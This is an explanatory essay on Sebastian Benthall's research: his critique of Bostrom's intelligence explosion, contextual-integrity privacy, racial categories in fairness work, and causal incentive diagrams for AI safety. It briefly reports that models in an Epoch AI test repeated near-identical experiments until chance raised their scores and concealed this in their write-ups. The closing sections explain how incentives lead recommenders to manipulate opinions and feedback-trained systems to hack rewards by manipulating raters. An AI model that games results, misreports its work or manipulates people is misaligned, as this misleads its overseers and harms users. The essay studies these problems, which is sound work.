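# Sebastian Benthall on causal foundations of safe AGI and fiduciary AI design

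## Who is Sebastian Benthall, and why did he reject Bostrom's superintelligence argument?

Sebastian Benthall is a research scientist at New York University (NYU) School of Law who works on data protection and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly using tools from economics and computer science. According to a biography in the online publication Phenomenal World, he holds a doctorate in Information Management and Systems from the University of California, Berkeley, and is a research engineer for Econ-ARK, an open-source toolkit for economic models whose agents differ from one another. He moved to NYU before he finished the degree. He signed *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, an essay on a new conference about fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, as a research scientist at NYU's Steinhardt school and a PhD candidate at Berkeley's School of Information.

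He is now research director and a senior research fellow at NYU's Information Law Institute. The institute lists the US National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the Sloan Foundation, the Future of Life Foundation and Microsoft as his funders. He has also kept a blog, Digifesto. Most of his work is co-authored, including a 2023 essay sequence on causal models of AI and a procedure for designing AI that upholds the duties of a fiduciary (a trusted agent, such as a trustee). He was the sole author of the paper against Bostrom, which he wrote while still at Berkeley.

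Much of this work bears on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as the people it serves intend, or in their interests. Economists and lawyers knew a version of this problem long before computers. In their version, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as a broker does for a client. The broker knows things the client doesn't and has his own interests, so the client needs some reason to trust him. Computer scientists use "agent" more broadly, for any system that acts towards a goal, whether or not it acts on anyone's behalf. The agent in Bostrom's scenario is of this broader kind, and it is dangerous because people would not have chosen its goal.

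### Bostrom's argument as a growth equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that a machine far more capable than people in nearly every domain could come to decide humanity's fate. Benthall (2015) broke Bostrom's argument into separate propositions to test its logic. He posted the short paper, *Don't Fear the Reaper*, as a preprint in 2017.

In Benthall's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, a research project builds a machine that can modify itself. Being more intelligent would help the machine achieve whatever goal its programmers gave it, so it works on its own intelligence. (Bostrom calls the general point instrumental convergence, meaning that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate ones.) Computers are easier to improve than brains, so each gain makes the next one come faster, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The explosion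 gives the machine what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough technological superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Its goals probably don't match human values, so people fare badly.

Benthall grants several of these steps for the sake of argument. He accepts provisionally that a sufficiently superior system would get its way, and he leaves the mismatch of goals to later work. His target is the explosion, which rests on a simple equation of Bostrom's:

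dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is the rate at which it grows. O is optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard the system is to improve. Some of the effort comes from outside, such as from a team of researchers, and some comes from the system itself, which contributes more as it gets smarter. In the simplest version, O = aI + b, where aI is the system's own contribution and b is everyone else's.

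If recalcitrance is a constant, k, the equation becomes dI/dt = (aI + b)/k. The growth rate is then proportional to the level already reached, plus a fixed amount, so I grows exponentially, as with compound interest. The solution is I(t) = (I₀ + b/a)·e^(at/k) − b/a, where I₀ is the starting level.

But why should recalcitrance stay constant? Bostrom, Benthall writes, does not mention that it might rise with intelligence, and there are ordinary reasons to expect a rise. If some improvements are harder to find than others, a system will pick the low-hanging fruit first and then search longer for each further gain. So he lets recalcitrance grow in a straight line too, R = cI + d:

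dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

When the numerator and denominator are divided by I, the two constant terms approach zero as I grows, so the growth rate approaches a/c. The system still improves, but by about the same amount in each unit of time.

For example, two systems both start at I = 1 with O = I + 1. Recalcitrance stays at 3 in the first and equals I + 2 in the second. Since I + 2 is also 3 at the start, both systems begin at the same speed.

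| Time | I when R = 3 | I when R = I + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 55 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 1,571 | 18.7 |
| 30 | about 44,000 | about 28 |

Benthall's arithmetic is sound apart from one harmless slip. He says that growth approaches a/c from below, but it can also approach from above if outside researchers do most of the early work. The result covers only recalcitrance that rises in a straight line, however, and it could rise in other ways. Suppose it starts at 3 again but climbs only with the square root of I + 1. Intelligence then grows with the square of time, and I reaches 71 at time 30, far short of an exponential but well ahead of the straight-line case. Or suppose that optimisation power rises with the square of intelligence, because a smarter system is both a better researcher and able to run more copies of itself. Growth is then exponential again, even with linear recalcitrance.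 The outcome depends on how fast O rises relative to R, and the low-hanging fruit argument implies that R rises but not how fast.

Benthall's logic also has a gap. He accepts that exponential growth would lead to a decisive advantage, and infers "much less catastrophic AI risk" from its absence. But one system could also pull far ahead through linear growth if the slope a/c were steep enough, and that slope could be anything. He points out that Bostrom supplies no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance. This also weakens his own conclusion, because without units nobody can say whether an intelligence of 28 describes a clever assistant or a world power.

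### Four ways to predict better

To reach a firmer conclusion about recalcitrance, Benthall focuses on prediction, a task every intelligent system needs to perform, rather than on intelligence in general. Hacking depends partly on predicting how computer networks will behave, and manipulation on predicting how people will. He reasons that if a system can't easily improve its own ability to predict, it can't produce an intelligence explosion on its own.

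His model of a predictor is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability the predictor assigns to a hypothesis H before it receives any data. P(D|H) is the probability of the data D if H is true. P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and P(H|D) is the updated probability of H given the data. The predictor can improve by computing the formula more accurately, computing it faster, starting from a better prior, or getting better data.

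Accuracy is limited because no update can be computed more accurately than a perfect one, and speed is limited by the hardware the system runs on. Improvement gets harder without bound as a system nears either limit, so Benthall lists the recalcitrance of both as infinite "at limit".

This is the weakest part of the paper, because proving that improvement has a ceiling doesn't show how near the ceiling is. Sorting a million records by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a better method needs about 20 million on the same machine. Provably, no method that sorts by comparison can do much better than that, so sorting is "infinitely recalcitrant" in the limit. Yet a system that began with the bad method could still improve by a factor of 25,000. Exact Bayesian updating is out of reach for any realistic number of hypotheses, so real learners approximate it with limited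 memory and time, and much of what we would call intelligence lies in approximating well. Bostrom's argument requires only enough room between human level and the ceiling for a machine to become dangerous, and the Bayesian analysis doesn't measure that room.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads three times in a row. A predictor that started with even odds now puts the probability that the coin is two-headed at 89%, while one that started at 1% puts it at about 7.5%. Both calculated correctly from the same data, so they differ only because of their starting assumptions, or priors. Benthall argues that a system cannot intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition whatever the system did not learn from data. A change made for no reason could help only by luck, and any reason for a change would have come from data. He therefore gives the prior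 infinite recalcitrance and calls it "unalterable".

That is fair for an idealised Bayesian agent, but engineers change the built-in assumptions of learning systems all the time. An image-recognition network that assumes a cat is still a cat in another corner of the picture needs far fewer examples than one that has to learn this. Designers try out many such assumptions and build the next system around the ones that work. An AI that does machine-learning research can do the same for its successor. These trials do count as data, but classifying them that way moves the gain from the "unalterable" row of the table to the data row, where no fixed limit blocks it.

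The conclusion depends on the data row. Benthall notes that better data need not mean more data, since a biased sample can make a perfectly computed prediction worse. He finds no upper bound on what good data can add, and he lists its recalcitrance as "unknown" because a system has to interact with the world to collect data, and the difficulty depends on that world. The same is true of buying faster hardware. He has therefore shown only that a sealed system, with fixed hardware and no new observations, would eventually run out of ways to improve itself. This is a useful result, but it is weaker than the claim in the abstract, where he "considers and rejects the possibility" of the catastrophe. An AI with internet access isn't sealed, and it would have more text available than it could read.

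He comes close to conceding this. In the closing discussion he says his case is "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, although the paper's subtitle calls it a refutation. He still maintains that people worried about AI should focus elsewhere. He expects many systems to compete for hardware and data, with no single one in control, and he thinks regulators of generic computing hardware and data storage may matter more to the outcome than the people who design algorithms.

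### AI research by AI in 2026

When Benthall wrote, nobody could observe a machine improving machines, but now there is some data. In September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from the AI company Anthropic, proposed three things for the public to track inside AI laboratories: how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each laboratory divides its computing power. It included figures from Anthropic's own operations. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure that made headlines, which was the share of research and development led by Anthropic's model Claude.

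IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. One instance of Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and another graded the task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but none was fully autonomous.

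This is evidence about O in the growth equation. The system's own contribution to its improvement, the aI in aI + b, is no longer hypothetical. But Claude did the grading, and the figure measures the share of tasks, not the speed of research. A company could hand over a quarter of its research to a machine and still go no faster.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its report on the speed of AI progress there, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR saw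 no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

That last finding counts against Benthall on recalcitrance, because so much extra effort should have produced less progress if improvements were already getting much harder to find. It isn't proof, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of what it redacted allowed several plausible readings. The missing units also matter, because the same progress can look linear on one scale of capability and accelerating on another. And this progress came from a company with people, new chips and new data, so it doesn't affect the result about a sealed system, though it does suggest that the sealed system was the wrong thing to worry about.

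A test by the research group Epoch AI seems at first to point the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each (GPUs are the chips used for training AI). Each model had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of that method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models re-ran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper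 in training still fell short of the full result.

I is hard to raise in this experiment, but slow growth in the equation can come from either high recalcitrance or low optimisation power, and the result favours the second explanation. People had already found the improvement, while the models lacked the skill to find it, or to carry it out once they knew of it. Such a shortage of optimisation power can pass quickly, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. The experiment also covers only a single task built around a single paper.

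The evidence better supports the claim about hardware. Each attempt at one modest discovery used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and Anthropic thought the division of computing power important enough to make it one of three public measures. Experiments cost money, as Benthall expected, and whoever controls the chips has some control over the pace of progress. But the comparison with algorithm designers doesn't hold. The human technique in Epoch AI's test was an algorithmic gain, and such gains let the same chips do more, so a fixed limit on hardware becomes looser over time. A limit on generic hardware would also affect other uses, because the servers that could train an AI can host a game or run a company's payroll. And one country's regulator has no authority over another country's data centres.

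Benthall still favored institutional solutions over engineering ones after the paper. Writing about the 2018 conference, he argued that computer science has very little to do with why large technology companies have so much power. He said these companies respond to profit, regulation and consumer behavior, and that well-meaning researchers were looking for "technical band-aids" for social and economic problems.

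## What did he argue about privacy norms, racial categories and liberal law?

Benthall turned to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to explain what institutions expect of software. Nissenbaum hired him as a researcher on a Pentagon-funded project and sat on his dissertation committee.

Nissenbaum defines privacy as the flow of information in line with the norms of its social context, whereas people often think of it as secrecy or as control over their own data. A context is an area of social life, such as health care, education or politics. It has purposes (such as keeping people healthy), roles (such as doctor, patient and insurer) and norms about who may pass on what information. Each norm has five parts: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the attribute (the kind of information) and the transmission principle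 (the condition under which it may flow).

In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Benthall and Cummings (2024) give a medical example of a privacy norm. A family doctor (sender) may send a specialist (receiver) a patient's (subject) medical record (attribute) when the patient requests a referral (transmission principle). Sending the same record to the patient's employer changes the receiver and breaks the norm. Blocking a flow can also violate privacy, as when patients cannot tell their doctors about their health.

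These five parts describe a norm but don't justify it. To judge whether a norm is legitimate, Nissenbaum considers the interests of the people affected, general values such as justice, and the purposes of the context. The secret ballot passes because it protects independent voting, which elections depend on. She favours established norms by default, so a company whose technology disrupts one needs to show that the new information flow meets these standards better.

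### How computer scientists used the theory

Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum (2017), in *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science*, examined how computer scientists had used the theory of contextual integrity. They searched Google Scholar and two large digital libraries of computing research, then looked for later papers that cited the ones using the theory. They excluded papers that discussed context without drawing on Nissenbaum and those that contributed too little to computer science. All three independently read the remaining 20 papers and answered a fixed set of questions about them. Benthall reprinted the survey in his dissertation, *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018), where it leads into a causal theory of "situated information flow".

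The computer scientists mostly kept the vocabulary of contexts and flows, but none of them justified their technical work by the purposes and values of a context. They relied instead on legal compliance, lists of security threats, or what users preferred and expected. They also used "context" differently. By the survey's coding, 11 of the 20 papers treat a context as a plain description of circumstances with no norms in it, and four reduce it to technical conditions, such as whether a phone's screen is on.

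In one of these papers, Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected data. Three quarters came from apps the user couldn't see at the time. The researchers counted a request as a violation if it went against what the user expected. But people get used to intrusive technology, as Benthall and colleagues warn, so by this measure an app maker could reduce violations by intruding until users expect it.

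Criado and Such designed a software agent for social networks that infers norms from behaviour and warns users who are about to raise a topic their group rarely discusses. But rare topics aren't always inappropriate. Friends seldom discuss serious illness, for example, yet it may be something they should hear about. The agent also has to keep track of everyone's past messages, and the design includes no norm about who may read them.

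Benthall and colleagues wanted computer scientists to measure social norms as well as individual preferences, and to consider information flows to platform operators, other companies and governments. They wanted theorists to explain what happens when relatives, colleagues and classmates share one platform and their norms conflict. Theorists also needed to address how norms change and how to treat stored data, since the theory covers only information that moves.

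In *Contexts are Political*, Benthall and the sociologist Bruce Haynes (2019) used field theory to examine how contexts form. Field theory treats social life as a set of arenas in which groups compete for position. Benthall and Haynes counted economic capital among the forces competing to shape social norms. This is awkward for a theory that presumes in favour of established norms, because a company rich enough to change what people are used to could establish norms that later excuse its conduct.

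### Adding noise to a norm

The 2017 survey also found no use of differential privacy, a method of adding calibrated random noise to limit what results reveal about any one person. A method is differentially private, with parameter ε, if for any two databases that differ in one person's record, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. A second parameter, δ, allows a tiny exception. At ε = 0.1 the ratio is at most about 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about that record, but at ε = 8 the ratio can reach nearly 3,000.

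Stronger privacy reduces accuracy. If a hospital publishes a count of patients with a standard kind of noise added, the count will be off by 10 on average at ε = 0.1, but by only an eighth of a patient at ε = 8. Early theorists suggested values of ε such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners have preferred 1 to 8, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

Benthall and Cummings propose letting the context guide the choice. They add a sixth part to Nissenbaum's norm, the transmission property, which describes how a system alters information in transit. For example, "with differential privacy at ε = 0.5" is a transmission property, whereas "with the subject's consent" is a transmission principle. The addition also extends the theory to statistics about many people, while the original version dealt with an exact message about a single subject.

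Their test case is the US census. The Census Bureau must publish population figures detailed enough for states to redraw electoral districts, but the law forbids it to publish anything that identifies an individual. It protected people by swapping some records between places until 2020, when it switched to differential privacy. Releases made with the two methods look identical under the five-part norm, because they have the same sender, receivers, subjects, attributes and legal conditions. The sixth part records the difference people were arguing about.

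Benthall and Cummings rule out the extremes of the privacy parameter ε, since a value of 0 makes the figures useless and an infinite value protects nobody, but they leave the choice of appropriate values to future work. The legal rule is yes-or-no while ε is a sliding scale, so somebody still has to decide how much risk counts as identifying a person.

In *PIMENTO*, Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) built the combination into a system for querying text such as doctors' notes. The system works on a database made from the notes, and a language model translates the hospital's privacy policy into rules that select the records each person may see. A researcher on an approved HIV study may ask how many patients got worse on a new drug, but a budget analyst may not. The system may still need to add noise to the researcher's answer, because an exact count could reveal whether a particular patient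 is in the group. It treats the records the researcher is already allowed to see as public and hides only the others, which can reduce the noise it has to add. Sadia and colleagues call this contextual differential privacy.

Nothing leaked in their tests as long as the policy was translated correctly. Current language models scored at most 89% on that translation, by a measure that penalises both omissions and wrong inclusions, so a person would need to check it. The hospital also writes the policy, and the software will enforce it whether it is good or bad, so nine years after the survey, compliance is still used as a substitute for legitimacy.

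### Where racial labels come from

Fairness researchers usually begin with a table of people in which one column, A, gives a protected category such as race, and define fairness in terms of that column. Demographic parity, for instance, requires a lender's algorithm to approve the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1), where Ŷ = 1 means approval. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) asked how people are assigned to the racial categories in column A.

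One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants, and a long statistical dispute followed. The racial labels in the data came from the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, and hardly anyone asked how its staff had assigned them. When Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked for their 2019 paper, *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, one of the ProPublica journalists told them he didn't know. They add that a person's recorded race can change between records within a single jurisdiction.

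Benthall and Haynes trace racial categories to law and politics. The US census counted people of mixed ancestry separately in some decades and not in others, until it settled in 1930 on the rule that any African ancestry made a person "Negro". Civil rights laws later used the same categories to fight discrimination. In their account, race is a status that institutions assign to people, and it is unequal by design. This creates a dilemma for designers, because a lending system that ignores race will learn the effects of segregation from its data and reproduce them, while one that corrects for race has to sort people into the official categories, which helps to entrench them.

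They propose solving this by looking for segregation directly, using unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels. For each person, the system records yes-or-no features for appearance (perhaps taken from photographs), social class and national origin. It adds up the features of everyone in a neighbourhood to produce one list of numbers per neighbourhood. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then finds the combination of features on which neighbourhoods differ most. Each person gets a score on that combination, a cut-off divides people into two groups, and these groups replace column A in an ordinary fairness rule. To find segregation in a social network, the system adds up the features of each pair of connected people instead.

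If migrants from one region live on the east side of a town and do poorly paid work, the leading combination would probably pick out that region and low pay, whether or not the census has a name for the group. Benthall and Haynes see this as a benefit, because the method could reveal discrimination that no law yet recognises.

They had neither built nor tested the system. They admit that the groups it finds may not match recognisable racial categories, and they suggest checking by collecting racial labels and comparing. So the labels come back as soon as anyone wants to know whether the method works. Anyone auditing a lender for discrimination has the same problem. In this invented case, the lender approves exactly half of each inferred group:

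| Inferred group | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 35 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| West | 5 of 20 | 45 of 80 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The lender passes the parity test for the inferred groups even though it approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a gap that an auditor without racial labels would not see.

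Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject the proposed solution. They argue that race has power over people's lives even though society constructed it, so measuring something else sidesteps the problem. Groups that make sense for housing may not make sense for courts or schools. People would also read "race-like" groups as race, just as customers of genetic testing companies do with their ancestry results.

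The proposal also fits badly with contextual integrity. It needs data on the appearance, class and origins of a whole population, and people who post a photograph for their friends don't expect a lender to classify their faces. The same paper also makes a more modest and more convincing recommendation, that whoever keeps racial labels should record who assigned each one, when, and in what circumstances. An auditor could then use the labels without mistaking them for natural facts.

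### Can liberal law govern AI?

With the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein, Benthall extends this suspicion of individual attributes to how the law views individuals. In the abstract for a Melbourne Law School talk, *Data Science and the need for collective law and ethics*, they describe liberal law as protecting people's capacity to make their own decisions. Data protection gives people a say over their data, property rights in data would let them sell it, and consumer law helps them choose well.

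Goldenfein and Benthall think this is largely incompatible with data science, because companies can now pursue their goals far more effectively than individuals can know and defend their own interests. They also argue that platforms have made the individual public and the market private. A trader in a street market shows everyone her prices and knows little about the people walking past. A ride-hailing company can see every trip but shows each passenger only the price of their own.

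*Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems* (2021) applies the argument to rules on privacy, markets and fairness. These rules can fall short of their purpose. For example, a person can refuse to share her data, but a company can still infer a lot about her from similar people who shared theirs. Competition should punish bad companies, but a platform that runs the market decides what buyers can compare. And a lender could satisfy demographic parity by offering ruinous loans to the same share of every group.

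Benthall and Goldenfein conclude that an AI will be only as ethical as the purpose of the social system that operates it, a purpose that today is mainly shareholder value. In alignment terms, an AI that does exactly what its operator intends is no better than those intentions. Purposes also justify norms in contextual integrity, and Benthall later made contextual integrity a step in designing fiduciary AI.

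A liberal can reply that the law never relied on organisations having good purposes. A baker sells bread for profit, but the bread is good because customers can go elsewhere and the law punishes bakers who poison them. If rights, liability and competition can make selfish organisations behave decently, an organisation's purpose doesn't limit how ethical its AI can be. A good purpose doesn't guarantee good AI either, since a charitable hospital can run a diagnostic system that misses cancers.

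Someone also has to choose the purpose. People disagree about what schools or newspapers are for, and individual rights matter most to those who lose that argument. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) compares liberal and collectivist outlooks in data science. It warns that the liberal outlook can end in technocracy and alienation, and the collectivist one in totalitarianism and dogmatism.

The liberal also doesn't have to imagine a customer who can outwit a platform. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, distinguishes agency from autonomy and argues that agency informs legal regulation. A liberal could build on this to say that people who manage their privacy settings badly are still agents whom the law should address with reasons. Hildebrandt, in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, starts from a relational view of privacy but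 still wants privacy to protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable" about individual persons. This protection becomes more valuable as companies get better at predicting people.

The case against individual rights is stronger on enforcement. A rejected applicant can't tell from one refusal that a lender approves 60% of one race and 40% of another, and a right to complain does little for someone who doesn't know she has grounds. Somebody has to compare thousands of decisions that the applicants themselves will never see. Regulators in liberal states can already do this for them, though they would need the racial labels. The problem therefore calls for collective enforcement of individual rights, which is a much smaller change than giving companies new purposes.

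## What can causal models show about privacy and about an AI's incentives?

Privacy rules often name the kind of information they protect, such as health or school records. A company that never receives a protected fact may still be able to infer it from facts that no rule covers. Benthall used causal graphs to explain when this can happen. He later joined a group of AI researchers who use similar graphs to ask what an AI system would gain by learning or changing something.

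A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. In his dissertation, Benthall gives the example of Alice's commute. Roadworks and accidents each cause heavy traffic, and heavy traffic or a badly set alarm makes her late for work. Someone who sees heavy traffic should think roadworks more likely. But if a film crew causes the jam on purpose, the jam is no sign of roadworks. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a change like the film crew's an intervention. It sets a variable from outside, which deletes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In Pearl's notation, "do" marks an intervention:

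P(roadworks | heavy traffic) > P(roadworks)

P(roadworks | do(heavy traffic)) = P(roadworks)

In a causal diagram, influence runs only forwards along the arrows, while evidence can also run backwards or sideways. If one building loses power, its neighbours probably have too, because they share a grid. Anyone who already knows that the grid has failed learns nothing more about the neighbours from the first building. Observing a shared effect, by contrast, can make unrelated causes informative about each other. Roadworks and accidents are normally unrelated, but if traffic is heavy and there are no roadworks, an accident becomes more likely. So an observation can block one path for evidence and open another. When every path between two variables is blocked, researchers call them d-separated, and neither carries information about the other.

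### What a signal reveals

Benthall used these rules to define information flow. He developed the definition in a dissertation chapter that began as a technical report with Michael Tschantz, and presented it as sole author in *Situated information flow theory* (2019). He adopted the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that a message carries information about whatever a suitably equipped observer could learn from it. The observer can learn only about things regularly connected with the message, and a causal graph describes those connections. In Benthall's definition, information flows when a message passes along an arrow, and the rest of the graph determines what the message reveals.

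Suppose a teacher privately tells each pupil their rank in a test. Eve hears that she came first, so she knows that Bob came second at best. The teacher told her only her own rank, and Bob told her nothing. She learned about him because both ranks come from the same list.

What a message reveals also depends on what the receiver already knows. Suppose A and B are fair coins, tossed independently, and C says whether they differ:

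| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | same |
| heads | tails | differ |
| tails | heads | differ |
| tails | tails | same |

If C is "differ", A is heads in one possible case and tails in the other, so the chance of heads is still 50%. The mutual information between A and C, which measures how much each reveals about the other, is therefore zero (I(A;C) = 0). But a receiver who also knows B can work out A exactly, so C gives that receiver one bit of information about A, the answer to one yes-or-no question (I(A;C | B) = 1).

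What a receiver can learn from C also depends on how often each coin lands heads. If B lands heads 90% of the time, a receiver who sees C but not B can still learn a lot about A, because whenever the coins match, A is heads with 90% probability. But the receiver has to know that B is biased, and would most likely learn this by watching many tosses.

A privacy rule that sorts data by type must classify C as either data about A or not, but the answer depends on who receives C. A ban on disclosing A would still let one company hold B and another hold C. Neither would know anything about A until they merged or traded data. In a real case from the dissertation, buying unscented hand lotion seems innocuous but correlates with early pregnancy.

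In the 2019 paper, Benthall draws three conclusions for policy. First, rules about transfers of data are more precise and easier to enforce than rules about flows of information. Second, categories of information make sense only relative to a class of observers and the background knowledge they can reasonably have. Third, companies are hard to regulate because they learn how things in the world are related by pooling data, so they can find meanings in a person's data that the person can't.

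US law contains both kinds of rule. Psychotherapy notes get special protection because of their origin, a therapist's record of a session. Education records, on the other hand, include information "directly related to a student", which is a matter of topic. The dissertation offers a mathematical reason to prefer rules about origin. Suppose a hospital's computer system keeps therapy notes away from its public outputs. Its designer can guarantee that, to someone who knows the system's ordinary inputs, the outputs reveal nothing further about the notes. Security researchers call this noninterference, and write it with ⊥ for "independent of":

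public outputs ⊥ secret inputs | ordinary inputs

Depression can lead to both a therapy session and an ordinary pharmacy bill, so figures based on the bills may reveal something about the notes. Benthall could prove the stronger guarantee, that the outputs reveal nothing about the notes to anyone, only by assuming that the world outside the system contains no such links.

Rules about where data comes from are easier to enforce partly because they cover less. A shop can obey every rule about medical records and still infer from a customer's lotion purchases that she is pregnant, which she may mind as much as a leak from her doctor. Benthall also admits that his models assume everyone knows the true causal structure of the world, which is "hardly ever the case". The models therefore leave out the gap in knowledge that he thinks makes companies hard to regulate.

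The dissertation then adds people who choose what to do with information, using the multi-agent influence diagrams of computer scientists Daphne Koller and Brian Milch. In one of its models, a firm buys data from another firm, which can harm consumers who took no part in the sale. Benthall (2022) later treated choosing the settings of privacy tools, such as how much noise to add, as an optimisation problem on an influence diagram. Benthall and Sivan-Sevilla proposed in *Adaptively Regulating Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that regulators use multi-agent influence diagrams to model companies' incentives and data flows.

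### The 2023 sequence

Influence diagrams are also the main tool of the Causal Incentives Working Group, which Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind leads. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a 2023 conference tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt, lists Benthall as a member. The group also published *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a sequence of five forum posts, that year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the introduction, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues argue that safety depends on causal ideas, because people want AI agents to influence the world in good ways and respond appropriately to instructions.

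Benthall is a named author of the introduction and the posts on causality, incentives and reward hacking, but not of the post on agency. All five posts are group work, and none lists who contributed which idea. Everitt, Carey and colleagues set out the main incentive concepts before the sequence, in *Agent Incentives* (2021), which Benthall did not co-author.

The group had announced six subjects: agency, incentives, misspecification, generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (roughly, whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off). The last three never got posts of their own. In the reward hacking post, the group promised a sequel on misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its rewards were right. A reader who asked about the sequel was told that it had got "stuck on the backburner" and that its content would largely come from a technical paper.

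### Four questions about an agent

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility, which is what it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent observes before it chooses. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, uses the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and must decide whether to water his lawn. When he decides, he has seen the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived.

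| Concept | Question about a variable X | Test on the graph | Mr Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent do better if it observed X before deciding? | Evidence can travel from X to the utility, given the decision and the agent's other observations | Forecast yes, newspaper no |
| Response incentive | Under the best policy, would a change in X change the decision? | Arrows lead from X to the decision by way of a useful observation | Weather yes, newspaper no |
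| Value of control | Would the agent gain from being able to set X? | Arrows lead from X to the utility, not counting useless observations | Weather yes, newspaper no |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent raise its utility by influencing X? | Arrows lead from the decision to X, and from X to the utility unless X is the utility itself | Grass yes, weather no |

Mr Jones would like to control the weather but can't, so the weather meets the criterion for value of control but not the one for an instrumental control incentive.

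None of the tests uses numbers, so an engineer can rule out an incentive without measuring anything. If a graph fails a test, no choice of numbers can produce that incentive. If it passes, at least one choice does, which shows only that the incentive is possible. *Agent Incentives* proved both results for a single agent making a single decision.

Suppose a recommender has to show a user either a neutral post or a polarising one, and its utility is the total number of clicks over two days. The post affects today's clicks directly, and it affects tomorrow's by shifting the user's opinion:

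post → clicks today

post → opinion → clicks tomorrow

Opinion lies on a path from the decision to the utility, so the graph passes the test for an instrumental control incentive. With some invented numbers:

| Post | Today | Tomorrow | Total | Tomorrow, as if opinion had not shifted | Total on that basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarising | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

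A system that maximises total clicks picks the polarising post, although the user is less likely to click on it today. A company with a duty of loyalty to the user would struggle to defend that choice.

To define the incentive exactly, Everitt and colleagues split the decision into two imaginary copies. One copy affects the world only through opinion, and the other affects it in every other way. The best combination here pairs the polarising post's effect on opinion with the neutral post's clicks today, for a total of 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Without the shift in opinion the total would be 1.0, so the first copy makes a difference of 0.2, and the incentive therefore exists. The graph would look the same if the shift were worth only 0.05, so it can't distinguish a strong incentive from a negligible one. In that case the incentive would still exist, but the polarising post would total 0.95, less than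 the neutral post's 1.0.

### Reward hacking and its remedies

In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply this analysis to systems that learn from human feedback. Reward hacking means scoring well on an objective without doing the intended task. For example, a language model might get high marks for a summary that sounds credible but misses the key points. People have to see a system's behaviour before they can rate it, so the behaviour can influence their preferences before they give a rating. The system therefore has an incentive to manipulate those preferences, just as the system in the recommender example has an incentive to manipulate the user's opinion.

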